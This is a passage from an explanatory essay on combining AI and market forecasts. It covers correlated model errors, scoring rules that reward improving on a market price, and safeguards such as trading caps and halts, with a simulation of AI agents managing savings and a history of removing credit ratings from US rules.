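Covariance intersection, the cautious rule, counts the price once but gives the lawyer's opinion only half its proper weight. It loses much more precision when the forecasts share no information. If ten independent forecasts each have a standard error of 10 days, their average has a standard error of about 3 days, but covariance intersection would still give 10.

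Its guarantee also depends on forecasters reporting their own errors honestly. It protects against unknown overlap between forecasts but can't correct a mistake they share. If the market price is based on a misread filing, all three answers in the table are too high.

### When another model adds nothing

If a reader can estimate the correlation between two forecasters' errors, there is a less cautious way to combine them. With standard errors σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the best weight on the first is

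(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If two forecasters have errors of 10 and 20 days and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, the best weight for the first forecaster is 0.8, and the combined error is 8.9 days. When ρ reaches 0.5, that weight is 1 and the second forecaster adds nothing. Many of the correlations researchers have measured among LLMs are at least that high, so a noticeably weaker model may not improve a forecast. A simple average would still give the weaker model half the weight and make the result worse.

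In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bots, alone and in teams, with professional forecasters. The best single bot scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below. Larger teams did worse, and a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse than the small teams. Metaculus attributes the decline in larger teams to the lower skill of the additional bots.

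Running one system repeatedly helps in a different way, by averaging out the randomness in an LLM's answers. In *AIA Forecaster*'s tests, accuracy improved sharply between one run and five, then only slightly up to 15. *AIA Forecaster* also tested giving ten forecasts to another LLM. When the LLM only read them and wrote its own answer, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average at 0.1140. A version that looked for disagreements and searched for evidence to settle them scored 0.1125. The gain is small, but it makes sense that new evidence would help more than another reading of the same forecasts.

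If every run makes the same mistake, though, there is no disagreement to investigate. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues that his bot's worst failure came from misreading a foreign-language website, and that he had since added a fact-checking step. Checking important sources even when all forecasts agree takes more time, but it could have caught the misread merger filing.

### Rewarding what a forecast adds

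Organizers can also give forecasters a reason to find new evidence. If *m* is the market price, *p* the forecast and *o* the outcome, they can pay according to

(*m* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)².

This rule pays forecasters for improving on the market price, so one who copies the price earns nothing. In the merger example, where the real chance is 40% and the price is 70%, a forecast of 40% earns 0.09 on average and a forecast of 72% loses 0.012. Forecasters still expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, because they can't affect the first term. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule similarly pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's price.

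Subtracting the price's score changes what organizers pay, but not how forecasters rank on the same questions.

Luck makes improvements on the market price hard to detect, especially small ones. If the market price is *m*, the real chance is *q*, and a forecaster always reports *q*, the average reward reaches twice its standard error after about 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)² unrelated questions. With *q* at 40%, this takes about 1,500 questions when the price is wrong by five points, compared with roughly forty for the merger market's much larger error. A contest that pays only the top few entrants also encourages entrants to gamble by moving away from the price without evidence.

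Another option is to reward each forecaster for how much the group's accuracy falls without them. But if two forecasters have found the same useful evidence, removing either one may not reduce the group's accuracy, in which case neither gets a reward.

Someone has to check forecasts against outcomes, whatever the forecasters are rewarded for. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, describes a GPT-4.1 prompt that its developers tuned to match the crowd forecast. The tuned prompt beat the original when they scored both against the crowd. In a live tournament of about 350 questions, however, the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original averaged 4.71. The review lists several possible reasons, including out-of-date crowd forecasts, but does not establish which is right.

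These tests need repeating because a model's knowledge becomes outdated. Metaculus therefore ranks models only on forecasts made within a year of their first one. It also runs a small tournament every two weeks to give builders quicker feedback. Testing on past questions is faster still, but one builder in Dhawka and colleagues' study spent about $1 per question and said it took at least 30 to 100 questions to learn much. The system may also find the answers to past questions online.

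### Checks before a program acts

Before trading, a program can reject a price that is more than a few minutes old or comes from a market where nobody has traded recently. These checks would not have helped Binance's customers in October 2025, when the exchange's price of 65 cents for USDe was current but very different from prices elsewhere.

Comparing several markets would have caught that error. If a program uses the median of three prices, one bad price can't push it outside the range of the other two. But the markets must be reasonably independent. If traders on three exchanges have read the same article about the merger, all three prices may be 70 cents. Lenders also risk losses if they wait whenever prices disagree.

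Limits on automatic actions can help even when nobody knows which price is correct. The Amazon booksellers could have refused to charge more than ten times the price of the cheapest used copy. Starting from $35.54, their prices would have stopped at $355 after about ten days instead of reaching $23 million. This limit would have held because the prices of used copies did not depend on the two programs, whereas a limit based on a rival's current price would have risen along with that price.

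Exchanges can also halt trading to give people time to investigate. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Halts can do harm, too. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual US shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt rule in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after two large falls triggered it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt closed the market. It is hard to know how far prices would have fallen without a halt, so these cases are weak evidence of whether halts help or harm.

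### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) compared several of these safeguards in a simulated stock market. AI agents managed clients' savings by forming views on 20 US shares, choosing how much of each to hold, checking risk and trading. The simulation combined real share returns from 1990 to 2022 with the effects of the agents' own trades. Some agents sold when markets became more volatile, and others halved their holdings after a client's portfolio fell 15%.

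The agents were rule-based, not LLMs, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models. In the main comparison, the agents managed 5% of the market, and about 80% of them used the same AI provider. The table shows how each change affected the market-wide falls that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Change | Effect on the falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | No measurable change |
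| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading on very busy days | 35% smaller |
| Different risk rules for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Spread-out trades, the cap and different risk rules together | 63% smaller |

Different views had little effect because they mostly moved money from one share to another. The whole market fell when many agents reduced their risk at the same time, whatever they thought of particular shares.

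Using more providers helped when only one of them failed. The market fell by 1.05% when the dominant provider gave its agents a falsely pessimistic view, but by only 0.19% when the faulty provider was one of ten equal ones. When every provider received the same false information, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether it had a dominant provider or ten equal ones. The combined limits on automation reduced that fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. The mistaken merger article is more like this case of shared false information, because any model could have read it.

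The combined limits had no measurable cost to clients. A very strict cap on trading worked almost as well alone as the three measures together, but it restricted agents on more than half of all days. In the combination, the cap restricted them on less than 1% of days because the other measures had already reduced the rush to sell.

Kohli's simulation has no investors who look for bargains when the agents sell, so real price falls might be smaller. The result on diversity also depends on having many shares to choose from, whereas in a prediction market on one merger, agents with the same mistaken view all push the same price in the same direction. The findings are therefore good evidence for limiting automatic trades, but weak evidence against using different models to make forecasts.

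### Removing credit ratings from US rules

US regulators have tried to reduce reliance on another kind of outside forecast, the credit rating. Before 2008, many financial rules used ratings from a few approved agencies to measure how safe a bond was. When highly rated mortgage securities failed, institutions that had relied on the ratings lost money at the same time. Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness.

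Bank regulators had replaced most references to credit ratings in their rules by 2013. They now ask banks to judge whether a borrower can meet its commitments, though banks may still consult ratings when they do so. For some complex securities, regulators replaced ratings with a formula. For foreign governments' debt, they used risk classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so banks still rely on a shared outside judgement for that debt.

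Ratings also remained common in private investment rules. In 2020, the Federal Reserve used them to help decide which companies' bonds its emergency programmes could buy, partly because it needed a standard it could apply quickly.

Regulators raised capital requirements in the same period, so it is hard to tell whether the change made banks safer. But the change suggests that removing a number from a rule is much easier than replacing the work that produced it. A company that bans its AI systems from using market prices could have a similar problem if the systems all switch to the same crowd forecast.

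### Accuracy now and independence later

It usually makes sense for a single forecaster to use a good market price. For example, combining *AIA Forecaster*'s forecasts with market prices made them more accurate on its harder set of questions. One small system also has almost no effect on the price, so it gains little by staying independent.

The result is very different if every forecaster copies. In the earlier model of a copied market price, errors lasted much longer once nearly all the money came from traders who repeated the last price. Each forecaster benefits from copying, but the loss falls on everyone who uses the price, as in Banerjee's restaurant queue.

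Partial independence is still useful. A developer could hide the market price from a system on a random tenth of its questions. If hiding it worsens the Brier score on those questions by 0.010, as it did in *AIA Forecaster*'s experiment with search, the average over all questions worsens by only 0.001. The developer also learns how well the system forecasts without a price, which is important to know before the price fails. The crowd benefits only if the system publishes those forecasts or trades on them.

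Small markets are probably the best place to start. Their prices tend to reflect less research, so a system loses less accuracy by ignoring them, and a single trader who has read the filing can do more to correct them.
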